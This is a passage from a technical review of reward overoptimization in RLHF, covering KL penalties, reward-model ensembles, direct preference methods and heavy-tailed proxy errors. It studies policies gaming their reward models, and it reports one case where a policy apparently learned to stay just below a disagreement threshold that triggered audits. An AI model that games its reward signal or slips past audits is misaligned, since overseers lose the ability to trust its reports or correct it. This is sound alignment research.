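The gap between 0.01 and 0.2 is some of the most direct evidence that the required KL penalty depends on the proxy, because the policy, prompts, labels and optimizer were the same in both cases and only the proxy changed. Computation can't explain the gap. Scoring each response with five reward models takes more computation than scoring with one, so if computation were the reason for the penalty, the ensemble should have needed a larger penalty.

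λ isn't a KL budget, and the same λ allows less movement when the proxy's scores are closer together. This is a possible objection, but combining scores doesn't narrow their spread nearly enough to support it. Even if five members' Gaussian scores were uncorrelated, averaging them would shrink the spread by a factor of 2.2, and taking the minimum would shrink it by a factor of 1.5.

More seriously, the gap is in the penalty needed to prevent a decline, which isn't always the penalty that gives the best result. Single reward models, like the cautious ensembles, achieved their highest final gold reward at λ = 0.01, even though that reward had fallen from its peak by the end. A developer who looked only at the final score would have chosen the same penalty for both. The only exception was the mean with noisy labels, which did best at 0.1.

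The experiment also used one family of language models and a coarse grid of penalties, so the true ratio could be well above or below twenty. The single-model curve is an average over five reward models that didn't all behave alike. In the best-of-n runs, the one with the highest validation loss showed no overoptimization, while others with lower losses did.

The peak may also lie at a higher KL than the PPO runs reached. When the researchers extended training to 10,000 steps at λ = 0.01, gold reward under the ensembles stayed close to its best level. This makes it less likely that the ensembles only delayed the decline. But a policy trained under a fixed penalty eventually stops moving away from the base policy, so extra steps don't necessarily reach a higher KL.

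The KL values for PPO are also inexact. The researchers estimated them as half the average squared log-ratio between the new and old probabilities, which can greatly overstate the divergence once a policy has moved far. If they applied this formula to whole responses, an estimate of 150 nats would mean a true divergence of at most about 17. The proxies can still be compared with each other, because the researchers used the same formula for all of them, but the values are not reliable as KL budgets.

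### Different pretraining makes a better ensemble

Ensemble members that start from the same pretrained model may share its mistakes. To test this, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size differed in their starting weights and in the sample of text they were trained on. They then fine-tuned each model five times on human preference data for each task, which gave 25 reward models per size per task.

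The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the standard deviation of their accuracy was less than one percentage point at every model size. Their scores diverged more on outputs optimized against one of them. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, 89% of the improvement in its score also appeared in the scores of reward models with the same pretraining, but only 76% appeared in the scores of those with different pretraining.

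The researchers compared two kinds of five-model reward ensembles, one whose members differed in pretraining and one whose members differed only in fine-tuning. A larger T5 model trained on the same human comparisons supplied the gold reward. With best-of-n sampling at n = 64, where KL is at most 3.2 nats, the optimized summary had a higher gold reward than one from the base policy for 90.0% of prompts using the ensemble with different pretraining, 87.3% using the ensemble with the same pretraining and 85.3% using a single reward model. Ensembling thus raised gold reward at the same KL, and any peak in gold reward lay beyond the range tested.

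The PPO runs went further. The table shows the gold reward for Reddit summaries after 20,000 training steps, with the ensembles using the mean. Smaller KL penalties let the policy move further from the base policy.

| Proxy | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.03 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million, single | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| 220 million, same pretraining | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| 220 million, different pretraining | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
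| 770 million, single | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| 770 million, same pretraining | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| 770 million, different pretraining | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion, single | 0.79 | 1.59 | 1.73 |
| 3 billion, same pretraining | 1.07 | 2.09 | 2.36 |
| 3 billion, different pretraining | 0.96 | 2.00 | 2.37 |

For the smallest proxies, different pretraining lowered the best penalty from 0.1 to 0.03, which suggests that the peak moved to a higher KL. For the 770-million-parameter proxies, it removed the decline at λ = 0.01, so the peak moved outside the measured range. The largest proxies showed no decline in any version, and the ensembles scored higher.

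Some of these differences are small, and a change in the spread of scores could explain part of a threefold change in λ. But the researchers also plotted gold reward against KL itself, and ensembles with different pretraining still achieved higher gold reward. On a dialogue task at λ = 0.025, the smallest proxies gave a gold reward of 1.22 with different pretraining and 0.04 with the same pretraining.

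The choice of judge also affected where the peak appeared. The gold model had been trained on the same comparisons as the proxies, so the researchers repeated the evaluation of the largest proxies with PaLM 2, a language model that hadn't been trained on them. This evaluation showed more overoptimization, with win rates falling at high KL. So when a gold model shows no peak within the tested KL range, a different judge may still show one.

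### Why shared errors survive

Eisenstein and colleagues found five changes in the policies' writing that ensembles failed to prevent, even when the ensemble members had different pretraining. About 8% of the answers in the dialogue data were lists, compared with roughly 50% of the policy's answers after optimization. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original post. Summaries trained for factual accuracy instead became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

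The earlier example of a reward model that learns to favor length shows why the members don't disagree about such changes. Suppose five reward models learn to add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for each extra sentence. Long after extra sentences stop helping, the mean still rises by 1 point per sentence, and the minimum by 0.8. A variance penalty with w = 0.5 stops the growth only at 50 extra sentences. Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation instead of the variance, and in this example that score would keep rising with every extra sentence.

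Adding members helps only with the errors that they don't share. If each member's error has variance v and any two errors have correlation c, the error of the mean has variance

v × [c + (1 − c)/k]

With c = 0.5, five members reduce the error variance by 40%, and an unlimited number would reduce it by only 50%. This may explain why Coste and colleagues saw a noticeable improvement from three members to four but little from four to five. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites Gleave and Irving's 2022 finding that disagreement within an ensemble was only weakly related to the reward models' actual errors, partly because the members came from one pretrained model.

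One of Coste and colleagues' sample answers contains an error that the reward models in the ensemble probably shared. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the PPO policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that Seattle–Tacoma was a major hub. The policy trained with the ensemble's variance penalty gave a more sensible answer without the repetition, but it put the airport about 70 miles from the city, when the real distance is about 14.

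A KL penalty complements an ensemble because it discourages text that the base policy rarely writes, even if every reward model scores that text highly. In the earlier example where K* was 8 nats, the proxy's errors reduced gold reward by 0.2 per nat. If half of that loss came from errors the ensemble's members didn't share, and the ensemble eliminated all of those errors, K* would rise to 32 nats, but gold reward would still fall beyond that point.

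### Cheaper forms of caution

Running five full reward models takes a lot of compute. Ahmed and colleagues instead used one network with three output layers, or heads, and took the minimum of their scores. They report that this reduced the decline they had seen with a single reward model under PPO, and achieved about the same gold reward as three separate reward models. Gold reward improved at high KL, but they don't report the KL at which it now peaks. Three heads on one network seem even more likely to share errors than separately trained models.

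Another lightweight option is to give each member its own LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a shared network. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites work in which ensembles of these adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of heads, but that ranking doesn't show how far either type of ensemble moves the peak.

Weight-averaged reward models (WARM), which Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2024, average the members' weights instead of their scores. This produces a single reward model that takes no more computation to run than any one member. A single model gives only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalize, and WARM is closer to the mean than to the cautious rules. *UMM-RM* says that weight averaging makes scores more reliable on unfamiliar text. According to the proxy-reliability rationale, more reliable scores should move the peak to a higher KL, but better reliability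 isn't itself a measurement of K*.

A reward model can also be made more cautious about responses that are further from its training data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) models which next words are plausible given the responses in that data, and calls a response unsupported if it contains any word that isn't. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported responses and 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones. Unsupported responses became more common as PPO continued.

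Dai and colleagues' method assigns the lowest possible value to unsupported words and leaves the other values unchanged, whereas an ensemble penalty can also lower the scores of familiar responses. They report less overoptimization than with the alternatives they tested. Their accuracy figures show the proxy becoming unreliable on the kind of text that optimization produces, but don't locate the peak.

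### Comparing reward models at equal n

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues compared proxies with 1 to 2 billion parameters from three model families, Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2. They tested every combination of policy family and proxy family, and trained all the proxies on the same pool of comparisons. Their main measure was the share of the proxy gain not matched by a gold gain, with both gains in standard deviations.

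At n = 64, this unmatched share averaged 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000. So at the same n, more of the improvement was real when the proxy had more training data. Gold reward didn't fall at any n up to 256 (about 4.5 nats of KL), so the peak was outside the measured range and the experiment can't show whether extra data moved it.

The researchers also tested whether a policy can exploit a proxy more easily when both come from the same pretrained model. Proxies overrated responses from their own family by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations more than proxies from other families did. But this bias was already present at n = 1 and barely changed with more optimization. Adding the same bonus to every response doesn't change which one scores highest, so it doesn't affect K*.

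When the researchers matched the proxies' accuracy, sharing a family changed the unmatched share by only 0.6 percentage points at n = 64. Under reinforcement learning at 4 nats, the estimated difference was close to zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±10 points. These results don't contradict Eisenstein and colleagues, who studied pretraining shared among ensemble members. An ensemble needs members that make different mistakes, whether or not they are related to the policy.

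Proxies from different families encouraged different failures. After training against the Qwen proxy, policies invented details about nonexistent laws, novels and companies in 97% to 100% of tests. After training against the Llama proxy, they did so in only 17% and 30% of tests, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. An ensemble of the two might catch both failures. It would help less with answers that adopt a user's mistaken suggestion. Both proxies scored these about the same as other answers, though their gold reward was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower.

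Wang and colleagues tried such an ensemble, using the minimum of the two proxies to train a Qwen policy with λ = 0.005.

| Result after 600 steps | Qwen proxy alone | Minimum of Qwen and Llama proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward (standard deviations) | 1.67 | 1.78 |
| Unmatched share of the proxy gain | 41% | 22% |
| Win rate over the base policy, according to separate judges | 66.6% | 61.4% |
| Average length (tokens) | 424 | 728 |

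The policy trained on the ensemble got a higher gold reward, but the judges, two language models from another family, preferred the policy trained on one proxy. The much longer answers may be part of the reason. The size of the drop in win rate is uncertain because there were only two ensemble runs and their win rates varied. Gold reward barely fell from its peak in either case, and the runs had the same λ rather than the same KL, so the comparison is about the quality of the final policy and doesn't show that the ensemble moved the peak.

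Developers can also use disagreement between proxies to choose which responses to check. In another experiment, the researchers audited a response whenever the Qwen proxy scored it much higher than the Llama proxy did. An audit replaced the proxy reward with the gold reward and subtracted a penalty if the proxy had overrated the response by too much. This raised the policy's win rate with the judges to 73.1%. Gold reward hardly declined with or without audits, so the audits again improved the policy without a measurable change in K*.

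The policy may have learned to avoid these audits. About 3.7% more responses than expected fell just below the disagreement threshold, though the difference from a run with random audits wasn't statistically clear. Random audits have no threshold for the policy to stay under, and they raised the win rate by about as much per audit as those triggered by disagreement.

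## Direct preference methods without a separate reward model

Ensembles and audits make a separate reward model harder to exploit, but direct preference methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. This is simpler and takes less compute. The policies still improve and then get worse as KL divergence grows, even though there is no separate reward model to exploit.

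### How DPO turns a policy into a reward model

The best-known direct method, direct preference optimization (DPO), dates from 2023. Its derivation starts from the tilted policy, the exact optimum of reward minus λ times KL:

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

Here Z makes the probabilities sum to one, and it is the same for every response to a prompt. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

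r(y) = λ log [π(y) / π₀(y)] + λ log Z

So any policy is the optimum for some reward function, and the policy's own probabilities reveal which one. The first term is the implicit reward. Nobody can calculate Z for real text, but the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the gap between two rewards, and Z cancels out of the gap. If annotators preferred response w to response l, the gap is

m = λ log [π(w) / π₀(w)] − λ log [π(l) / π₀(l)]

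and the predicted probability of their choice is 1 / (1 + exp(−m)). DPO adjusts the policy's weights to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. This is ordinary reward-model training, except that the scores come from the policy itself.

In the three-response example, the tilted policy at λ = 1 has implicit rewards of −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97 for A, B and C. These are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2, each lowered by log Z.

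The coefficient λ determines how far a given preference moves the policy. If annotators prefer C to B 73% of the time, the reward gap is 1 and the log-ratios should differ by 1/λ. The probability of C relative to B then becomes 2.7 times what it was under the base policy at λ = 1, and 22,000 times at λ = 0.1.

But λ restrains the policy less in DPO than in PPO, because PPO applies the penalty to responses the policy has just written, while DPO samples no responses during training. A typical dataset also has only one label per pair, so no other label conflicts with it, and a larger gap always fits it better, whatever λ is.

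Two other direct methods, IPO and SLiC, treat large gaps differently. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) write all three methods as minimizing the average of a function g(m).

| Method | g(m) | Loss at m = 0 | Loss at m = 1 | Loss at m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + exp(−m)) | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
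| IPO | (m − 1)² | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Beyond a gap of 1, SLiC's loss stays flat and IPO's rises, so of the three, only IPO pushes the policy to narrow a gap that has grown too wide.

### The same rise and fall

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. For each method and size, they tried seven values of λ and trained for one pass through the data. In place of the gold reward, they used a version of GPT-4 to compare each policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

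With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. When λ was small, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best within the first quarter of training, after at most 23,000 comparisons, and then got worse as KL kept rising. This is compatible with the finding that more comparisons make a better proxy, because each DPO training step adds optimization as well as information. A developer who stops early to limit KL therefore also gives up most of the data.

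A win rate from 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so any single dip could be noise. The pattern is more convincing because it recurred across methods and with a Gemma 2 model on a different dataset.

The researchers then fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula to the win rates. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL, the form of the best-of-n formula, did about as well. The results therefore support plotting against √KL, but not the logarithm in the reinforcement-learning formula in particular.

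Ordinary training statistics don't show where the win rate peaks. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons had little or no relationship with the win rate. IPO showed a weak relationship, but only because larger models did better on both. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) explains that a training step can improve the model's ranking of a pair in the dataset while shifting probability to bad responses outside the dataset, so the loss improves but the win rate falls.

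### Have the 2024 curves held up?

GPT-4 hadn't labelled the training data, so some of the decline could reflect disagreement between GPT-4 and the human annotators about what makes a good summary. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) removed this ambiguity in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* by using one gold reward model both to label the comparisons and to judge the results. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the Reddit task. At λ = 0.01, DPO and most of the variants designed to restrain it peaked after training on 30–40% of the data and then declined.

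*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes humped curves as common among direct methods. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025), which also reports overoptimization in DPO, links it to wordy answers and forgotten knowledge. It found that redundancy in the network's internal representations increased more when λ was smaller.

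The retests therefore strongly support the hump-shaped curve and its early peak. The exact formula has less support, and the retests provide little evidence on whether the effect of model size, discussed below, extends past 7 billion parameters.

### Length explains only part of it

Human comparisons tend to favor longer answers, and DPO amplifies this preference, but length does not seem to be the only cause of the decline in win rate. When Rafailov and colleagues penalized length in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate still rose and then fell, possibly more sharply, and at low KL the length-penalized policy did worse than the standard one.

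The benefit of a length penalty can also depend on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues compared length-penalized and standard DPO against the preferred answers in a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Length-penalized DPO had the higher win rate when a reward model was the judge (83.9% to 81.8%), but the lower one when GPT-4 was the judge (58.0% to 71.1%).

Rafailov and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in the implicit reward could be explained by response length. Length explained much more of it for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and more at smaller KL budgets for every model size. They suggest that a policy with limited capacity or a small KL budget relies more on simple features such as length.

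Length is unlikely to explain most of the decline, because policies depended on it most at the lowest KL. However, these figures are shares of a total that grows with KL, so the absolute effect of length could grow even as its share shrinks.

### What the comparisons leave undecided

A dataset of comparisons covers a tiny fraction of possible responses, and DPO's loss is the same for policies that differ only on the rest. Suppose annotators compare responses A and B twice, and each wins once. Any policy that gives A and B the same log-ratio minimizes the loss, regardless of how it distributes probability among the other responses.

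| Policy | A | B | C | KL from the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 nats |
| Mostly C | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 1.22 nats |
| Almost never C | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.18 nats |

C appears in no comparison, yet the second policy nearly always produces it. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that, under conditions that conflicting labels can satisfy, infinitely many policies minimize the loss while assigning probability to responses outside the data.

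So there is still a proxy to exploit. The second policy is the exact KL-penalized optimum for a reward function that scores C 3.8λ above A and B, and no comparison supports that higher score. A separate reward model might also overrate C. But if it scored all three equally, PPO's KL penalty would favor staying at the base policy, while DPO's loss would be the same at the base policy and the second policy.

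Nguyen and colleagues offer a mechanism for why training would drift towards such responses, which indifference alone doesn't explain. Near the base policy, DPO's loss contains a term proportional to the square of the gap between log-ratios. If the compared responses come from the current policy, minimizing this term has the same effect as penalizing KL. With a fixed dataset, this no longer holds once the policy has moved. The term then lowers the probabilities of both responses in a pair, and the lost probability has to go to other responses, including ones outside the dataset.

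In a four-option example, the squared term pushed the policy in nearly the same direction as a true KL penalty when λ was large, but it could push the opposite way when λ was small.

Rafailov and colleagues saw a similar drift when they trained a small network on a single comparison between two sequences. All three direct methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. In their language-model experiments, the probability of preferred responses fell both while the policy was improving early on and while it was getting worse later. Developers therefore can't treat such a fall as a sign that the policy has passed its peak.

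To address this, Nguyen and colleagues weight each comparison by how likely its two responses are under the current policy relative to the base policy, and they cap the weights. As the policy moves away from the data, the weights shrink and training nearly stops. At λ = 0.01, the weighted policy settled at about 30 nats without declining. Chi-squared preference optimization, which adds a stricter divergence penalty, also avoided the decline. The weighting adds very little computation, so the policy stops because it runs short of relevant comparisons, as the proxy-reliability rationale would suggest.

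### Training on the policy's own responses

Another remedy is to draw new pairs from the current policy throughout training. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared this online approach with training on a fixed dataset, using IPO for both. An 11-billion-parameter gold model labelled the comparisons in the fixed dataset. The offline policies learned directly from these comparisons, while the online policies learned from new pairs labelled by a proxy that had been trained on the same comparisons.

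On all four datasets, performance rose and then fell with both approaches, but online training reached a higher peak and generally did better at the same KL. The online policies had no additional gold labels, so the improvement must have come from how they used the existing ones. However, online training takes more computation and brings back the separate proxy that direct methods remove.

A wider range of responses isn't enough to explain the gap. Tang and colleagues saved every pair from the online runs, shuffled them, and trained new policies offline on the shuffled pairs. This barely helped, except on one dataset. Light shuffling did no harm, so the pairs apparently need to come from roughly the current policy. Nguyen and colleagues' squared term works as a KL penalty under the same condition.

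The same experiment is close to the accuracy test suggested earlier for separate reward models. Tang and colleagues measured the proxy's accuracy on the pairs the policy produced at each stage of online training, and found that it fell as the policy moved away from the original data. They think this partly explains the decline in win rate, but don't report whether accuracy at a given KL predicts the peak.

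Online training can still overoptimize, as Raychev and colleagues' online DPO runs showed in 2026. The starting policy may matter too. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report more reward hacking during online training when the earlier DPO stage used a larger λ. But they tested only three values, and three results would fall in that order by chance one time in six.

### Fresh labels in rounds

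Iterated training collects new gold labels on the latest policy's responses before each round. The most detailed evidence on overoptimization comes from PPO with separate reward models rather than from direct training. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model.

In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 nats and fell below its starting level. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the base policy stayed above that level even at high KL. Combining the comparisons from every round worked best, but using only the newest batch also prevented the collapse. That batch was no larger than the first, and the reward model was the same size. The main change was that the comparisons now covered responses from an optimized policy, which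 is strong evidence that the useful KL range depends on which responses the proxy's training data covers.

The gains shrank after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. These results count against Gao and colleagues' formula for refreshing the proxy, which implies that each extra round should raise the peak by the same amount. They aren't a clean test, though, because the formula assumes that each round continues from the previous policy, while Wolf and colleagues' best runs started again from the base policy. Runs that did continue often began from an already overoptimized policy and recovered only with difficulty.

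Iterated DPO should benefit similarly, since new comparisons would correct the implicit reward on the responses the policy has started to generate. How far this would move K* is unknown, because Wolf and colleagues didn't train policies directly on the comparisons.

### Model size changes the policy and the proxy together

In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the base policy than the 6.9-billion-parameter model at the same λ, and its performance began to decline almost immediately. The larger model performed much better and was less prone to overoptimization. With IPO, its performance hardly declined.

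This resembles Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models have a smaller loss coefficient, but the result for direct methods is harder to interpret because the policy and the implicit reward model are the same network. A larger network may score responses more accurately, write better ones, or both. It also takes more computation per training step.

Tang and colleagues kept the proxy fixed and increased the policy from 770 million to 3 billion parameters. The larger policy's peak was higher but came at a similar KL, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment. This suggests that the implicit reward's quality explains more of the size effect in DPO than the policy's capacity does. However, the two policies started from different base policies, so their KL values aren't strictly on the same scale.

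*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically why the two kinds of capacity need separate treatment. It compares DPO with training on a separate reward model, assuming unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the ideal policy | Equal | DPO is at least as good |
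| Policy can't | Separate reward model is at least as good | Either can be better |

In the bottom-left case, even online DPO may not catch up. These results compare final policies at a fixed λ, so they don't predict K*, but they show that the effect of a larger model can depend on which part was limiting performance.

Direct methods provide clearer evidence that saving computation is not the only reason to limit KL divergence. For a given model size, Rafailov and colleagues' runs used the same number of comparisons and training steps at every λ, so they took about the same computation but reached very different KL divergences. A developer can therefore move the policy further without extra computation by lowering λ, but in these runs the win rate fell.

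Separating the effects of policy size and proxy quality would require a grid of experiments. Researchers could train DPO models of three sizes on the same comparisons, freeze each one's implicit reward, and use it as an ordinary reward model for policies of all three sizes. If K* changed only with the source of the reward, proxy quality would explain the size effect. Policy capacity would also matter if K* differed between policies trained on the same reward.

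The grid should also include a conventional reward model of each size. Tang and colleagues found that offline policies used as classifiers reached about 70% accuracy on the training comparisons, while separate preference models of the same size reached 70–90%. The implicit reward may therefore be a worse proxy even with the same network and data. Changing only the price of computation, as proposed earlier, would then isolate its effect.

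## When the same KL means different amounts of risk

A KL budget is only useful if each nat of KL divergence adds roughly the same risk from one run to the next. The risk per nat differs between optimizers, and in some cases the proxy's error can be enormous even when the KL divergence is tiny.

### Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n

Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed much more KL than best-of-n, both to improve gold reward and to overoptimize. The two methods look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of KL. PPO still needs a larger gain in proxy reward at first to match the gold reward of best-of-n, though its gold reward eventually peaks higher.

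Part of PPO's extra KL probably achieves nothing. The tilted policy has the highest possible proxy reward at any given KL, and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work arguing that best-of-n is almost as efficient. If PPO uses more KL to reach the same proxy reward, it must be making changes that the proxy doesn't reward. Suppose each response has 50 places where the base policy chooses between two synonyms with equal probability. A policy that always chose the first synonym would be 35 nats from the base policy, but its responses would be no better or worse. Conversely, Gao and colleagues point out that a very small, well-aimed change could alter a policy's behavior substantially within a small KL budget.

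K* therefore depends on both the proxy and the optimizer. If gold reward peaks at 10 nats under best-of-n, a developer who gave PPO the same budget would probably stop it much too early. A PPO budget of 50 nats would be impractical for best-of-n, which would need about 10²² responses per prompt to reach it.

The comparison also counts against KL as a measure of computation. Under best-of-n, each additional nat takes more computation as KL grows. Under PPO without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so each additional nat takes fewer steps. PPO also needs only one response per prompt after training, while best-of-n has to repeat its search for every prompt. Ortega and colleagues were arguably describing a search from scratch, whereas PPO saves its results in the policy's weights. KL alone therefore doesn't determine the computation required, which also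 depends on the optimizer and on how often people use the trained policy.

### The penalty sweep

Gao and colleagues also trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, using several values of the KL penalty λ. At a given KL, a larger λ raised the proxy reward but didn't change the gold reward. The larger penalty only made gold reward level off sooner, much like stopping the run early. The team therefore used no penalty in their other PPO experiments.

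They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They also don't know why PPO's implicit KL penalty seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit one.

The sweep seems to conflict with experiments in which a penalty helped, such as those by Coste and colleagues. But many of those experiments compared gold reward at the end of fixed-length runs. Suppose gold reward peaks at 50 nats and a run without a penalty finishes at 150. A penalty that holds the policy near 50 nats will produce a much better final policy because it stops the policy near the peak, even if both runs had the same gold reward at 50 nats.

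The same explanation could apply to the DPO results in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024). After one pass through the training data, DPO's summaries had a win rate of 55.8% at λ = 0.05 and 14.7% at λ = 0.005. The stronger penalty helped, but the two policies are at different distances from the base policy, so the comparison doesn't show that gold reward improved at a fixed KL.

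*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) provides a closer test, although with simulated robots. Its planner samples 256 plans near those of a policy that imitates demonstrations, scores them with a reward model trained on preferences, and acts on a weighted average. A lower λ gives high-scoring plans more weight. Within each task, results at different values of λ fell near a single curve with the same form as the best-of-n formula, αd − βd², with an R² between 0.79 and 0.99. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that λ mostly selects a point on a fixed curve. But the planner only reweights plans it has already sampled, so it is more constrained than PPO. For PPO, the best check would be to repeat the sweep with other hyperparameters and plot gold reward against KL.

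### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no KL

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identifies a more basic problem with KL budgets. It models the proxy as the gold reward plus an error. It proves that if the error has a heavy tail, a policy can reach any proxy reward, however high, at any KL, however small. A heavy tail means that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential, e^(−at).

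Suppose a response is either ordinary, in which case the proxy scores it correctly, or an exploit that the proxy overrates by t points. Both have the same gold reward. The new policy produces the exploit with probability 1/t, which raises the average proxy reward by about 1 point and leaves gold reward unchanged. The KL divergence depends on how rare the exploit was under the base policy.

| Error t | New probability of the exploit | KL if its base probability is 1/t³ | KL if it is e^(−t) | KL if it is e^(−t²/2) |
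|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.37 nats | 0.67 nats | 4.7 nats |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.082 nats | 0.94 nats | 50 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.013 nats | 0.99 nats | 500 nats |

With the heavy tail (1/t³), the larger the error, the less KL the policy needs for the same proxy gain. If the policy used an exploit overrated by a million points once in 10,000 responses, the average proxy reward would rise by 100, with a KL of only 0.003 nats. The other two tails are light. With the exponential tail, a gain of 1 point takes close to 1 nat whatever the size of the error, and with the Gaussian-like tail, the largest errors take the most KL.

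The "catastrophe" is that the policy loses all its improvement over the base policy, not that it becomes terrible. Kwa and colleagues prove that if gold reward has a light tail, its average returns to the base level as KL goes to zero. By the same argument, a very small KL budget prevents a large fall in gold reward, provided that extremely bad responses are also rare enough. So a small budget can keep gold reward close to the base policy's level even when a high proxy reward doesn't indicate any real improvement.

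The proof shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under a fixed penalty, proxy reward and KL would probably both keep growing, possibly along with gold reward. They worry more about a hard KL budget. Once an exploit produces most of the proxy reward, making it more extreme raises average proxy reward more than improving ordinary responses does, so they think gold reward would probably end up near the base level.

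Changing the measure of distance wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. They also consider an optimizer that accepts only responses above some proxy score. If the errors are independent of gold reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually returns average gold reward to the base level. If the errors have a light enough tail and gold reward has no upper limit, average gold reward grows without limit.

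### Checking the tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues then tested two public reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model, a more realistic base policy. Starling's scores for the Llama text and Pythia's scores for the random text were roughly normally distributed, so both looked light-tailed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for the random text were light-tailed.

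Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. A policy that used it in 1% of responses would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base policy and gain about 0.02 points of proxy reward. (The paper reports a gain of 0.026, but its figures give 0.019.) Selecting the highest-scoring ordinary responses would gain far more for the same KL.

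This is reassuring, but the test covered only two reward models and searched a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The risk depends on whether errors keep growing over the range an optimizer can reach, since scores on a finite set of texts always have a maximum and so can't strictly be heavy-tailed. The test also measured the reward itself, while the theorem concerns the error in it, though Kwa and colleagues consider it unusual for the errors to be heavy-tailed when the reward is not.

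### Light tails don't rule out a decline

Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall, which seems odd if reward models have light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues think it fell because the errors depend on gold reward. In their example, gold reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Responses within 1 point of the average have random errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the proxy scores all other responses perfectly. The errors average zero at every level of gold reward.

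If an optimizer keeps only responses above a proxy threshold, its KL divergence is the logarithm of 1 divided by the share it keeps.

| Proxy threshold | KL | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 nats | 0 |
| 0 | 0.7 nats | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1.0 nats | 0.74 |
| 2 | 2.0 nats | 0.57 |
| 3 | 3.0 nats | 0.34 |

Gold reward rises and then falls even though every error comes from a normal distribution. At a threshold of 3, about 97% of the responses kept are mediocre ones with large errors in their favor, because excellent responses are rarer than such errors. The paper says average gold reward tends to 0 as the threshold rises, but it recovers slowly towards 1, because the better mediocre responses need smaller errors to pass the threshold. A developer who knew only that the proxy was unbiased and light-tailed would have no warning of the fall in gold reward.

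### Why chi-squared divergence limits the damage

Huang, Zhan and colleagues argue that chi-squared divergence, the χ² in the correlated-proxies bound, is a better measure of how far one can trust a proxy. If e(y) is the proxy's error on response y, the change-of-measure inequality is

average of |e| under π ≤ √[(1 + χ²) × average of e² under π₀]

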